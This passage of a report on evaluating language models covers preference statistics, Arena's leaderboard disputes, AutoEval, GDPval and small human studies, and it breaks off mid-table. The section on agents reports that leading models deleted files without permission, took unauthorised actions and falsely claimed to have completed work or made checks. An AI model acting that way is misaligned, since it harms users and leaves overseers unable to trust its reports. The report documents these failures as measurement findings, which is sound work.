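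A saving of 12.2% implies a correlation of 0.35 between the judge's verdicts and people's, or 67 to 68% agreement if verdicts are balanced. Current judges may do better. Norman and colleagues' best judges agreed with people on about 85% of the MT-Bench pairs that people didn't call ties, which would save 49% of the human judgments on such pairs. If a fifth of all pairs are ties, the overall saving falls to about 39%, because the judge's choice has no predictive value on tied pairs.

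Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the saving from a small pilot, but 100 verdicts are too few for a precise estimate. With that many verdicts and a measured correlation of 0.35, the true saving could be anywhere from 3 to 27%. Overestimating the saving makes the final confidence interval wider than the laboratory planned, but it doesn't bias the win rate.

This method also treats human verdicts as the truth, so if raters miss errors that a strong judge detects, the correction moves the result towards the raters' mistakes.

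### Sending people only the difficult pairs

One way to avoid having people judge pairs on which the judge is obviously right is to use several judges, accept their verdict where they agree, and send people the rest. This biases the result if the judges share a bias.

Suppose two judges both favour long answers and agree on 4,000 of 5,000 pairs. On those 4,000 pairs they give the new model a win rate of 55%, while people would give it 50%. People judge the other 1,000 pairs, where the judges disagree, and also give it 50%. The combined result is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54%, although people have no preference. The 1,000 human judgments the laboratory paid for don't correct this bias, because they include none of the pairs on which the judges agreed.

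The solution is to give every pair a known chance of human review, and to weight each human verdict by one divided by that chance. For example, people could judge a random tenth of the 4,000 pairs and half of the 1,000. Each gap in the first group then counts ten times and each gap in the second counts twice. The average gap is −5 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the correction is

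(400 × 10 × (−5) + 500 × 2 × 0) / 5,000 = −4 points,

which brings 54% back to 50%. A plain average of the 900 gaps would give only −2.2 points. The chances must not be too small, because a pair with a 1% chance of review counts a hundred times if it comes up, and a few such verdicts could dominate the result.

Choosing these chances well brings a modest gain. Kim calculates that collecting more human judgments on the types of item the judge predicts poorly saves up to 12.9% compared with sampling all types equally. This figure is for a judge with a ρ² of 0.8 on one type and 0.1 on the other. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%.

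Some methods keep adjusting each pair's chance of human review as verdicts arrive. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most corrections don't allow this, because they assume that earlier preferences don't affect what is judged next. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a method that allows it in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. It sends pairs to human reviewers at a uniform rate until it has at least 30 human verdicts, then estimates which pairs have the least predictable verdicts and sends those more often. A minimum chance of review protects against extreme weights.

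To avoid ties, Boubdir and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much their answers differed and took the most different first. Pairs at the bottom of the list have no chance of review under this method, so no weighting can recover the win rate on the full set of prompts. Adding a random sample from the rest of the list would fix this.

Spreading comparisons evenly can help when there are many models to rank. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *UNICBE* that an even spread across models and prompts minimises sampling error. Their method also favours the pairs of models with the most uncertain win rates, and on AlpacaEval's prompts it needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random selection. GPT-4o judged those comparisons, but the researchers also tested the method on human verdicts from MT-Bench.

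### Stopping early

A laboratory can also save judgments by stopping the test once the result is clear. Checking repeatedly at the usual threshold causes too many false alarms, so the laboratory has to set a stricter one before the test begins. With five equally spaced checks, requiring a lead of 2.41 standard errors at each check, instead of the usual 1.96, keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

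For a margin of 0.05 and 90% power, such a test takes at most about 1,270 decisive judgments, 20% more than a test of fixed size. If the margin really is 0.05, it stops after about 720 on average, and if the margin is 0.10, after about 315. Stopping early saves as many judgments as using a fairly good judge, and more when the models are further apart than expected. But if the models are equally good, the test nearly always runs to the end.

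Stopping early also exaggerates the winner's lead, as a small test does. A new model with a true share of 55% must still win at least 57.6% of the first 254 or so judgments for the test to stop at the first check. The laboratory can report an estimate adjusted for the stopping rule instead of the raw share. It can also choose to stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough, which Chaganty and colleagues mention as an addition to their method. This distorts the win rate less, because the interval's width hardly depends on which model is ahead.

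An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that have, say, a 95% chance of all containing the true value, so researchers can check the results after every judgment and stop at any point. Gao and colleagues combine one with their selective review. On Chatbot Arena data, they needed about 870 human verdicts for an interval ten percentage points wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best rival method. But a plain 95% interval of the same width needs only about 384 verdicts and no judge if the researchers fix the sample size in advance. The freedom to stop at any point therefore requires many more verdicts, and a laboratory that can plan a few checks doesn't need it.

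Bayesian methods offer similar freedom. Kher and colleagues point out that their probabilities remain valid when earlier results determine which prompt to run next, provided their statistical model is right. However, their verdicts come from an automatic judge, so running more prompts can't show whether people would agree with those verdicts.

One experiment in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) adds an LLM judge's verdicts to a sequential test comparing two models, in a setting that requires the judge to be equally accurate on both models' answers. This assumption is doubtful if the judge favours one model's style or belongs to the same family as one of the models. The weighted correction doesn't need it, because the human sample measures any difference in accuracy.

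## What do public voting sites add, and what do they lose?

Visitors to a public voting site write the prompts and judge the answers, and in return they use the models for free. The best-known site is Arena, which researchers at Berkeley launched in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any request, and two models answer side by side under hidden names. The visitor votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or continues the conversation until one model does better. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and its operators discard conversations that mention a model or its maker.

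By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The vote total had passed 10 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### From votes to ratings

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models, except that each score belongs to a whole language model instead of a single answer. On Arena's published scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If R(A) and R(B) are the ratings of two models, the chance that A wins a decisive vote is

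1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

A 100-point lead therefore means that A should win 64% of the time. The last column of the table gives the sample size for a direct test between the two models, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Rating gap | Stronger model's share of decisive votes | Votes needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 50,800 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 35 points | 55.0% | 1,040 |
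| 100 points | 64.0% | 134 |

Neighbouring models on the leaderboard are often only a few points apart, a gap that few users would notice and that is hard to measure. When a model wins about half its contests, 1,000 decisive votes determine its rating to within about 21 points either way, and getting within five points takes about 18,500 votes.

Chiang and colleagues had Arena show pairs of models of similar strength more often, because those pairs need more votes. They corrected for the uneven sampling with the same weighting that a laboratory needs when it sends some pairs to human raters more often than others.

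### What visitors contribute

Visitors to public voting sites provide judgments for free. At AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents each, 10 million judgments would cost $3 million. Visitors also write the prompts, so the person judging an answer, unlike InstructGPT's contractors, usually knows what the request meant. New prompts arrive every day, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the exact questions in advance than with a fixed test set.

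The results are also public, so a small company or a university group can see how its model compares with those of the largest laboratories without paying to test any of them. Arena released its ranking software in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026, so outsiders can check some of its work.

Arena has much less control over its test than a laboratory does. Its voters are self-selected, unlike HUMAINE's recruited groups, and receive no training. The mix of prompts also changes, so a model's rating can shift because visitors have started asking for different things.

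### Versions that rarely meet

A developer wants to know whether a new version of a model beats the old one, but Arena mostly provides indirect evidence of this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audits 243 public models using about 2 million battles, Arena's term for comparisons. Those models form 29,403 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair only about 68 battles.

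Arena's rules make direct comparisons between versions even rarer. Its September 2025 policy allows it to retire a model when a newer one in the same series arrives (LMArena, 2025). The policy also requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model, so two unreleased checkpoints are never compared directly. A developer who uses Arena to choose between them must rely on their results against other models, which can take about four times as many votes as a direct test.

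Comparing two models through their results against a third can still give a good estimate. In Chiang and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo won 76% of its battles with Claude 2.1, and an older GPT-4 won 59%. Dividing the odds gives GPT-4 Turbo a predicted win rate of 69% against the older model, and it won 68% of their 2,564 battles. But the method works less well with Mistral Medium in the same data. Mistral Medium won half its battles against both the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which suggests that those two are equal, yet the older GPT-4 won 59% of its 2,227 battles with Claude 2.1. Chance may explain part of this, since one of Mistral Medium's two results comes from only 382 battles. A single score may also be unable to describe how a model does against every other.

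### Why Elo depends on the order of matches

Arena originally used the Elo system, which updates ratings after each match. If A had an expected chance E of winning and scored S (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), then

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E),

where K controls how far one result can move the rating. Beating a stronger opponent earns more points than beating a weaker one.

Suppose that models A and B both start with an Elo rating of 1400, K is 16, and each wins ten of their 20 matches. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, A finishes at about 1376 and B at 1424. A gained fewer points per win as its rating rose, then lost more points in its first defeats because it was the favourite. The 48-point gap implies that B would win 57% of future matches, although the two have won equally often. If B had won the first ten and A the last ten, A would be 48 points ahead.

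Elo ratings give more weight to recent matches. This makes sense for chess players, whose recent results may show that they have improved, but a frozen language model has the same ability in every match. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 matches at a time and reshuffled the results. When the better model won 60% of matches, its rating was reliably higher. When it won only slightly more than half, a single ordering of the matches could put the worse model ahead, especially with a large K, the factor that sets how much each match changes a rating.

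Averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles made them much steadier. But when K was very small, the ratings sometimes moved too slowly to reach the right order. In one simulation, model A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K set to 1, the averaged ratings still put C about 19 points above B. The Bradley–Terry model avoids both problems by fitting all the results together, so the order of votes doesn't affect Arena's current ratings.

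### How secure is first place?

Even when a ranking is fitted to all the votes together, a narrow lead can depend on a few of them. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough, compared with 92 of 3,355 on MT-Bench.

These are worst cases, because the researchers chose the votes that mattered most. Losing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The result means Arena's top two models in that dataset were practically tied, but it is weak evidence about models further apart. MT-Bench may have been steadier because its leading models were further apart, or because it used experts and fixed prompts.

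Chiang and colleagues handle near-ties on Arena by counting a model as worse than another only when its whole confidence interval lies below the other's, so several models can share first place. This protection is lost when a company or a journalist ignores the intervals and announces a single winner. Anyone who could recognise a model from its style could also easily manufacture a lead of two votes.

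### Testing many versions in private

Arena lets companies test models under false names before release, and Singh and colleagues argue that this distorts the ranking. They found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon between January and March 2025. All of Meta's appeared shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43.

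The highest score among many variants of a model is partly luck, as it is among many checkpoints. If a company submitted 27 identical copies of one model and each got 1,000 votes, each rating would have a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 results lies on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the top-rated copy would look about 22 points better than it is.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's image-reading models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

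Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company exploits this noise when it picks the highest of many scores.

The larger dispute is about how much companies gain from testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality. They report in one passage that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width determines the size of the gain. Arena's own simulation used identical submissions and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough calculation above gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible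 as the gain from luck alone.

The two simulations measure different things. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while random error from 1,000 votes produces only 11. Most of the gain would therefore come from real differences between variants. Arena regards this as a benefit because it sees helping a company find its best model as the purpose of a benchmark. But the winner is the variant that Arena's visitors like best, and a competitor that submits only one model can't select a winner this way.

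For example, Arena said in April 2025 that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta had entered was customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced the statement on his blog. Arena also released over 2,000 of the model's battles and added the version that the public could download. A buyer relying on the original ranking would have been judging a different model from the one on offer.

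### Unequal access to the votes

Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received much of the data. They estimated that OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together got 29.7%. A model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to about 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller company. Arena had also removed 205 of the 243 public models from battles without announcing it, and its official list of retired models had only 47 entries.

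| What Singh and colleagues reported | What Arena replied |
|---|---|
| Fully open-source models received about 9% of the data | Open models of all kinds made up 40.9% |
| Arena offered private testing to selected companies | Any company could test, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% | Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes |

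The first dispute is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues' shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%. On the second dispute, a right to submit variants is of little use to a group that doesn't know about it, and Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories. However, Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

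Arena's third reply was fair at the time, because a result from an LLM judge doesn't show that live voters would respond the same way. More recent evidence from Arena points towards the critics' conclusion. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, using 5 million of its votes, and that the model rose to second place on Arena's live leaderboard. Images may differ from text, and the training also used explicit quality criteria. Still, a company with millions of Arena's votes probably has an advantage on Arena.

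### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to state openly that all companies may test several variants and to mark which models it has retired. It also said that if a company tested more than ten models at once, Arena would label the new model's score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

The September 2025 policy goes further by keeping a preliminary label on any model tested anonymously before release until it has enough fresh votes, and by publicly listing every retired model. Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck. If the highest-scoring of the 27 identical copies gets another 2,000 votes and Arena still counts the original 1,000, its undeserved lead falls from 22 points to about seven.

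Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every variant and limiting each company to about three variants at a time. The policy does neither, and Arena still gives the results for unreleased models only to the company that made them. Before these changes, Arena had defended its rules by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that this misses the main point, because a company that can hide its failures has an incentive to keep trying. Hiding them also withholds useful information, since 26 weak attempts and one good one would be evidence of how reliably a company builds models.

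Under the policy, Arena also continues to show highly rated models more often, which it defends as better for visitors. The weighting prevents this from biasing the ratings, but highly rated models still get a larger share of the data.

### Separating style from substance

Visitors vote quickly and may reward an answer for looking thorough. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It cites a vote for an answer that invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. However, Surge AI competes with Arena for customers, and one company's judgments are a weak standard. Chiang and colleagues report that Arena's votes agreed well with experts' votes. Both findings could be right if they come from different kinds of prompt, or if Surge AI counted it as a disagreement when one side chose a tie and the other picked a winner.

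Arena tries to remove part of the effect of appearance with style control. It adds measurements of each answer's style, such as its length and its use of headings, lists and bold type, to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = score(A) − score(B) + b × (style of A − style of B).

The program estimates b from all the votes, then ranks the models by their scores alone. For example, suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, but A's answers are one unit longer and b is 0.25. A would win 56% of votes against B, which an ordinary ranking would show as a 43-point lead. Style control attributes that lead to length and gives A and B the same score. When LMArena first controlled for length and formatting, the ranking changed.

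Like AlpacaEval's length correction, style control can remove part of a model's deserved lead. It also can't detect a short, plainly formatted answer that is wrong. In July 2026, Arena addressed that problem more directly by adding a separate leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

### Predicting the votes

Collecting votes on a new model takes time, so at the end of July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which predicts the votes and produces a ranking in less than an hour. Arena trains a reward model on millions of past votes. To rank a new model, Arena has it answer real prompts from the site and uses the reward model to estimate the chance that a visitor would prefer each answer to another model's. Arena then computes the usual ranking with these estimates in place of votes, and labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

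To check the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. It claims a correlation above 0.98 with the rankings from visitors' later votes. Testing only on later models is a good design because the reward model could not have learned from votes on them. But a high correlation is easier to reach when the models vary widely in quality, as with AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.98.

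Arena's results for pairs of models are more useful to a developer. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. With a 10-point gap, the higher-rated model is preferred only 51.4% of the time, so AutoEval's accuracy would be impressive if most of the pairs were that close. It would be less impressive if the 90% figure also includes pairs with much wider gaps, because all the errors must then come from the few pairs between 10 and 15 points apart.

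Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models before a full vote, and the evidence supports that use. AutoEval is a poor basis for a final decision about a small improvement, because the reward model may score a new style of answer inaccurately, and on a new model's first day there are no visitor votes to reveal the error. Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the preferences of Arena's visitors, including any preference for confident answers or decorative formatting.

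### Agents, and what they did without permission

Votes between two answers work badly for agents, so Arena (2026) uses an A/B test instead of a side-by-side test for its agent leaderboard. It gives each user one agent with a randomly chosen model and compares how the sessions turn out. Because the choice is random, no model gets easier jobs than another on average. The first version measured five things, including whether users marked the task a success, whether they praised or complained about the result, and whether the agent tried to use tools that didn't exist.

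Arena noticed that agents sometimes presented unfinished work as complete, and a satisfied user may never find out. On 8 October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index covering 27 models and 90,000 sessions. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the index measures failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. Arena found that newer models did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. But even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they hadn't made.

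Arena's index is clearly better than vote counts for judging alignment, because it covers what the agent did as well as whether the user was pleased. If the sessions were split evenly, each model would have about 3,300, roughly enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. The index still depends on how Arena decides that an action was unauthorised, which may be unclear when the user's instructions are vague. Arena later revised its agent scoring, which changed many models' results, so a developer who compares a new model's score with its predecessor's has to make sure that Arena calculated both in the same way.

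### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena began as a university project, but in September 2025 it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which analyses models for laboratories and other businesses. Constantin reports that its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. Some customers therefore pay Arena for analysis while competing for places on its public leaderboard.

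Arena has reasons to stay honest, since its evaluations are valuable only while people trust them, and outsiders could use its public data and software to detect some kinds of manipulation. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* reports that the founders stress "structural neutrality" in the method. A company can't simply buy a higher score if visitors vote without knowing the models' names and a published formula turns their votes into scores.

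That protects the calculation better than the decisions around it. Arena chooses how often a model appears, when to retire it, which votes to filter out, how many private variants to accept and which adjustments to apply. It could make each choice in good faith and still lean towards what suits its largest customers. Those customers have leverage because, as Arena's chief executive acknowledges, its income depends on how much they use the service and isn't guaranteed from year to year. Singh and colleagues' findings about unequal access mostly predate the paid service, so they can't show that payment caused it. There is also no public evidence that Arena has changed a ranking for a customer.

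The conflict matters less to a developer who uses Arena as one check among several than to an investor or buyer who treats first place as proof of quality. Arena could reduce the conflict by publishing how many variants each company tested privately, how those variants scored and whether the company was a paying customer.

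## What do laboratories and university groups do in practice?

Laboratories publish less about their own tests than Arena does about its leaderboard, so outsiders know only part of how a company decides whether to release a new model. An efficient procedure would score every checkpoint automatically, have paid raters judge the best few, and test the finalist in a live trial. OpenAI has documented each of these kinds of test, but has not documented using them in this order or for every model.

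### How do laboratories stage their tests?

The table separates what OpenAI has documented from what a reader has to infer. It draws on OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (March 2026), and on the company's accounts of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

| Kind of test | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores | Language models looked for errors in GPT-5.2's answers | Every checkpoint gets such scores |
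| Paid raters | Raters compared presentations by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | Only a few candidates reach the raters |
| Early testers | Outside companies tried GPT-5.2 and commented on it | Their comments can delay a launch |
| Live trial | An A/B test preceded the GPT-4o update | Every new model gets one |
| Gradual release | GPT-5.2 reached users in stages | OpenAI compares the two versions during this period |

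The last inference is the weakest, because OpenAI says the release is gradual to keep ChatGPT smooth and reliable. That is a reason to limit the load on its computers, and it doesn't require comparing models.

The difference in cost makes it plausible that laboratories screen checkpoints automatically before testing some of them with people. In an older Interconnects post, Lambert puts the price of one AlpacaEval run at $5 to $15, so scoring 20 checkpoints would cost $100 to $300. By the earlier estimates, testing all 20 with people would cost about $6,300 with crowd raters and $2.1 million with experts. Even a large company therefore has a strong reason to screen automatically first when a test needs experts.

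There is less evidence about other companies. Singh and colleagues found that Meta, Google and Amazon had tested private variants on Arena, so these companies collected public votes on unreleased models. How they weighed those votes against their own tests is unknown.

Automatic scores can depend heavily on how a company runs the models. OpenAI reported that answers containing errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. Both models could search the web in that comparison, and the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, it fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, or by about 6%. Other language models checked the answers, and OpenAI warns that these checkers may make errors themselves.

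The choice of prompts can also favour the new model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors in earlier answers, and found that its answers were 18% less likely than GPT-5.2's to contain any. OpenAI doesn't state which model had given the flagged answers. If it was GPT-5.2, the prompts were ones where the old model was known to be weak, so an equally good model with different weaknesses would have looked better. Such a test is a sensible way to check that a company has fixed known faults, but it overstates the improvement on ordinary requests.

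### What do the announcements disclose?

OpenAI's recent announcements give clear preference results but few of the details needed to judge them. Two of the three results below come from GDPval, a test in which experts compare a model's work with a human professional's.

| | GPT-5.4, presentations | GPT-5.4, GDPval | GPT-5.2, GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Preferred 68.0% of the time | 83.0% wins or ties | 70.9% wins or ties |
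| Baseline | GPT-5.2 | Human professionals | Human professionals |
| Raters | Human raters, number not stated | Not stated | Expert judges, number not stated |
| Number of prompts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Blinding | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Confidence interval | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Public prompts | Not stated | 220 GDPval tasks | 220 GDPval tasks |

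Only the presentation result compares a model directly with its predecessor. The raters' reasons were better aesthetics, more visual variety and more effective use of generated images, so the result is mainly evidence about appearance and doesn't show whether the figures on the slides were right.

The reliability of the 68% figure depends on the number of judgments, which OpenAI didn't report. With 1,000 independent decisive judgments, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 71%. With 50, it would run from 55% to 81%. A test in which GPT-5.4 won 17 of 25 presentations would also give exactly 68.0%, but that result wouldn't be statistically significant. OpenAI probably ran a larger test than that, but readers can't check.

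OpenAI published much more about InstructGPT in 2022 than these product announcements include, such as the size of the test set and a separate result from held-out raters. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI was writing a research paper, but a line giving the numbers of prompts, raters and ties and the confidence interval would fit in any announcement.

### GDPval, a test with expert raters

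GDPval is the best-documented recent example of a laboratory paying experts to judge long pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and commercial property, in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, and five times on average.

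The published results come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and the files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt against the professional's work. That made nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional would need to do the task itself. Testing one model therefore took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, or about $200,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier.

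The 1,980 comparisons are not independent, because each task is used in nine of them. If verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons carry about as much information as 580 independent ones. New tasks would have added more information, but each one is expensive because a professional has to write it, do the work and answer the reviewers.

Blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged, so an expert who had used the models could have guessed which one had produced a document. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

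Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. The experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. It was especially strong on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, including calculations and following instructions. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much the experts cared about appearance, and a buyer who mainly needs correct figures might reasonably prefer GPT-5.

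A second group of experts examined the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. They judged its work acceptable but weaker in about half the cases, and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. About 3% of cases were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the experts disagreed with the original verdict and thought GPT-5's work was better. This kind of follow-up shows how serious the losses are, which more comparisons wouldn't.

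### Can GDPval's automated grader replace the experts?

OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to choose between the model's work and the professional's. It agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The agreement measure gives half credit when one verdict is a tie and the other isn't.

On these figures, the grader agrees with experts almost as often as another expert does, but a program that always picked the professional's work could do as well. Patwardhan and colleagues give win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Averaged over those four models, such a program would agree with experts about 71% of the time, although it would give every model the same score. The comparison is rough because the grader's 66% also covers models from other companies.

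The grader also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, the ones OpenAI most needs to test. The researchers link this to models' tendency to favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't use the internet or run programming languages other than Python, and handled sounds other than speech poorly. They offer the grader as a cheaper way to get a rough result and still recommend human experts.

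### How should later GDPval scores be read?

OpenAI's headline figure for GDPval counts ties as wins, which makes progress look faster than counting each tie as half a win. OpenAI published the wins separately for three models, so readers can calculate the usual win rate for those.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Wins or ties | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 38.8% | 37% |
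| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 70.9% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 74.1% | 67% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the headline figure, which counts ties as well as wins, rose by 32 points, and the win rate rose by 23. These large gains support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 performs at or above the level of human experts on these tasks. But with 21% ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score about 60% on the headline figure, not 50%, so 70.9% is about ten points above parity, not 21. The difference between GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro is three points on the headline figure but ten points if only wins count.

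OpenAI gives no such breakdown for GPT-5.4's 83.0%. If ties were as common as for GPT-5.2 Thinking, its win rate would be about 72%.

GDPval compares successive models only indirectly, by testing each against professionals' work. From win rates of 60% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 37% for GPT-5, the formula for a common opponent predicts that experts would prefer GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5 about 72% of the time. The same formula overestimated InstructGPT's lead in two direct tests, so the true figure may well be lower. The professionals' work will also become less useful as a baseline if models beat it nearly every time. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested using the work of stronger models as the baseline instead.

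OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2, which let it generate more intermediate reasoning before answering. In the original study, more reasoning effort improved the results for o3 and GPT-5, and a prompt that made GPT-5 check its documents for errors raised its win rate by five points. Part of the 12-point gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 may therefore come from the settings. The comparison is a fair test of the best each model can do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

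GDPval's tasks are also unusually well specified. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Ordinary requests are often vague, and the main score doesn't measure how well a model handles them.

### How do university groups stage a test?

A university group has documented its sequence of tests more fully than OpenAI has. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) studied which layers of a language model to fine-tune. They trained eight versions each of a Qwen and a Llama model, adjusting a different block of neighbouring layers in each version, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

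They then tested the models in stages:

1. An automatic measure of how well each version predicted recorded human preferences, on 300 prompts, determined which block of layers to use.
2. The researchers fixed that choice before generating any answers for the later tests.
3. LLM judges compared the chosen version with one that had adjusted all the layers, using prompts from a separate set of 1,000.
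4. Three people compared the same two versions on 120 further prompts for each model.

The human raters saw the answers in random order, without the names of the versions, and could call a tie.

| Human verdicts | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layers preferred | 114 | 133 |
| Ties | 100 | 69 |
| All layers preferred | 146 | 158 |
| Win rate for chosen layers | 45.6% | 46.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 39.9 to 51.4% | 40.2 to 53.1% |

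Neither result is significant, but the test makes it unlikely that adjusting only the chosen layers, about a third of the total, reduces the win rate by much more than ten points. A developer who is short of computer memory might accept that risk.

For Llama, the two LLM judges that compared answers in pairs gave the chosen layers win rates of about 47% and 46%, almost the same as the human result, although they matched the human majority on only 58% and 66% of individual prompts. The judges' results were statistically significant because they covered more prompts. The human test would have needed about 1,150 prompts, with three verdicts on each, to detect a difference of this size reliably. For Qwen, the judges gave the chosen layers about 48% and 49%, which was less close to the human result.

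Chen and colleagues also checked each rater's consistency with six repeated prompts. Consistency was 83% for Qwen and 89% for Llama, which fits 15 and 16 matching verdicts out of 18. These results rule out random clicking, but 18 repeats are too few for a precise estimate. A more serious limitation is that the raters read Chinese translations of the prompts and answers. A translation can remove awkward phrasing from one answer or add it to another, so people reading the original text might reach different verdicts.

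The human raters compared two ways of fine-tuning and did not compare a fine-tuned model with the original. The main evidence that Qwen improved on its original model is an LLM judge's scores, which rose by 0.15 on a five-point scale. Using human raters only to compare the two fine-tuned versions is a reasonable way to spend a small budget, because that choice was harder than the one between a fine-tuned model and the original.

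### What can a small human check support?

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots give better answers when they receive a description of the user's current state, such as how focused the user is. The researchers work for Area 2 AI, a company that develops such descriptions. They used the same kind of side-by-side test that is used for fine-tuned models, but compared answers from the same model with and without the description, so the study measures the effect of changing the prompt rather than of fine-tuning.

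Two raters from outside the company divided 600 pairs between them and gave usable verdicts on 599. Both raters judged 120 of the pairs so that the researchers could measure agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| What the two raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
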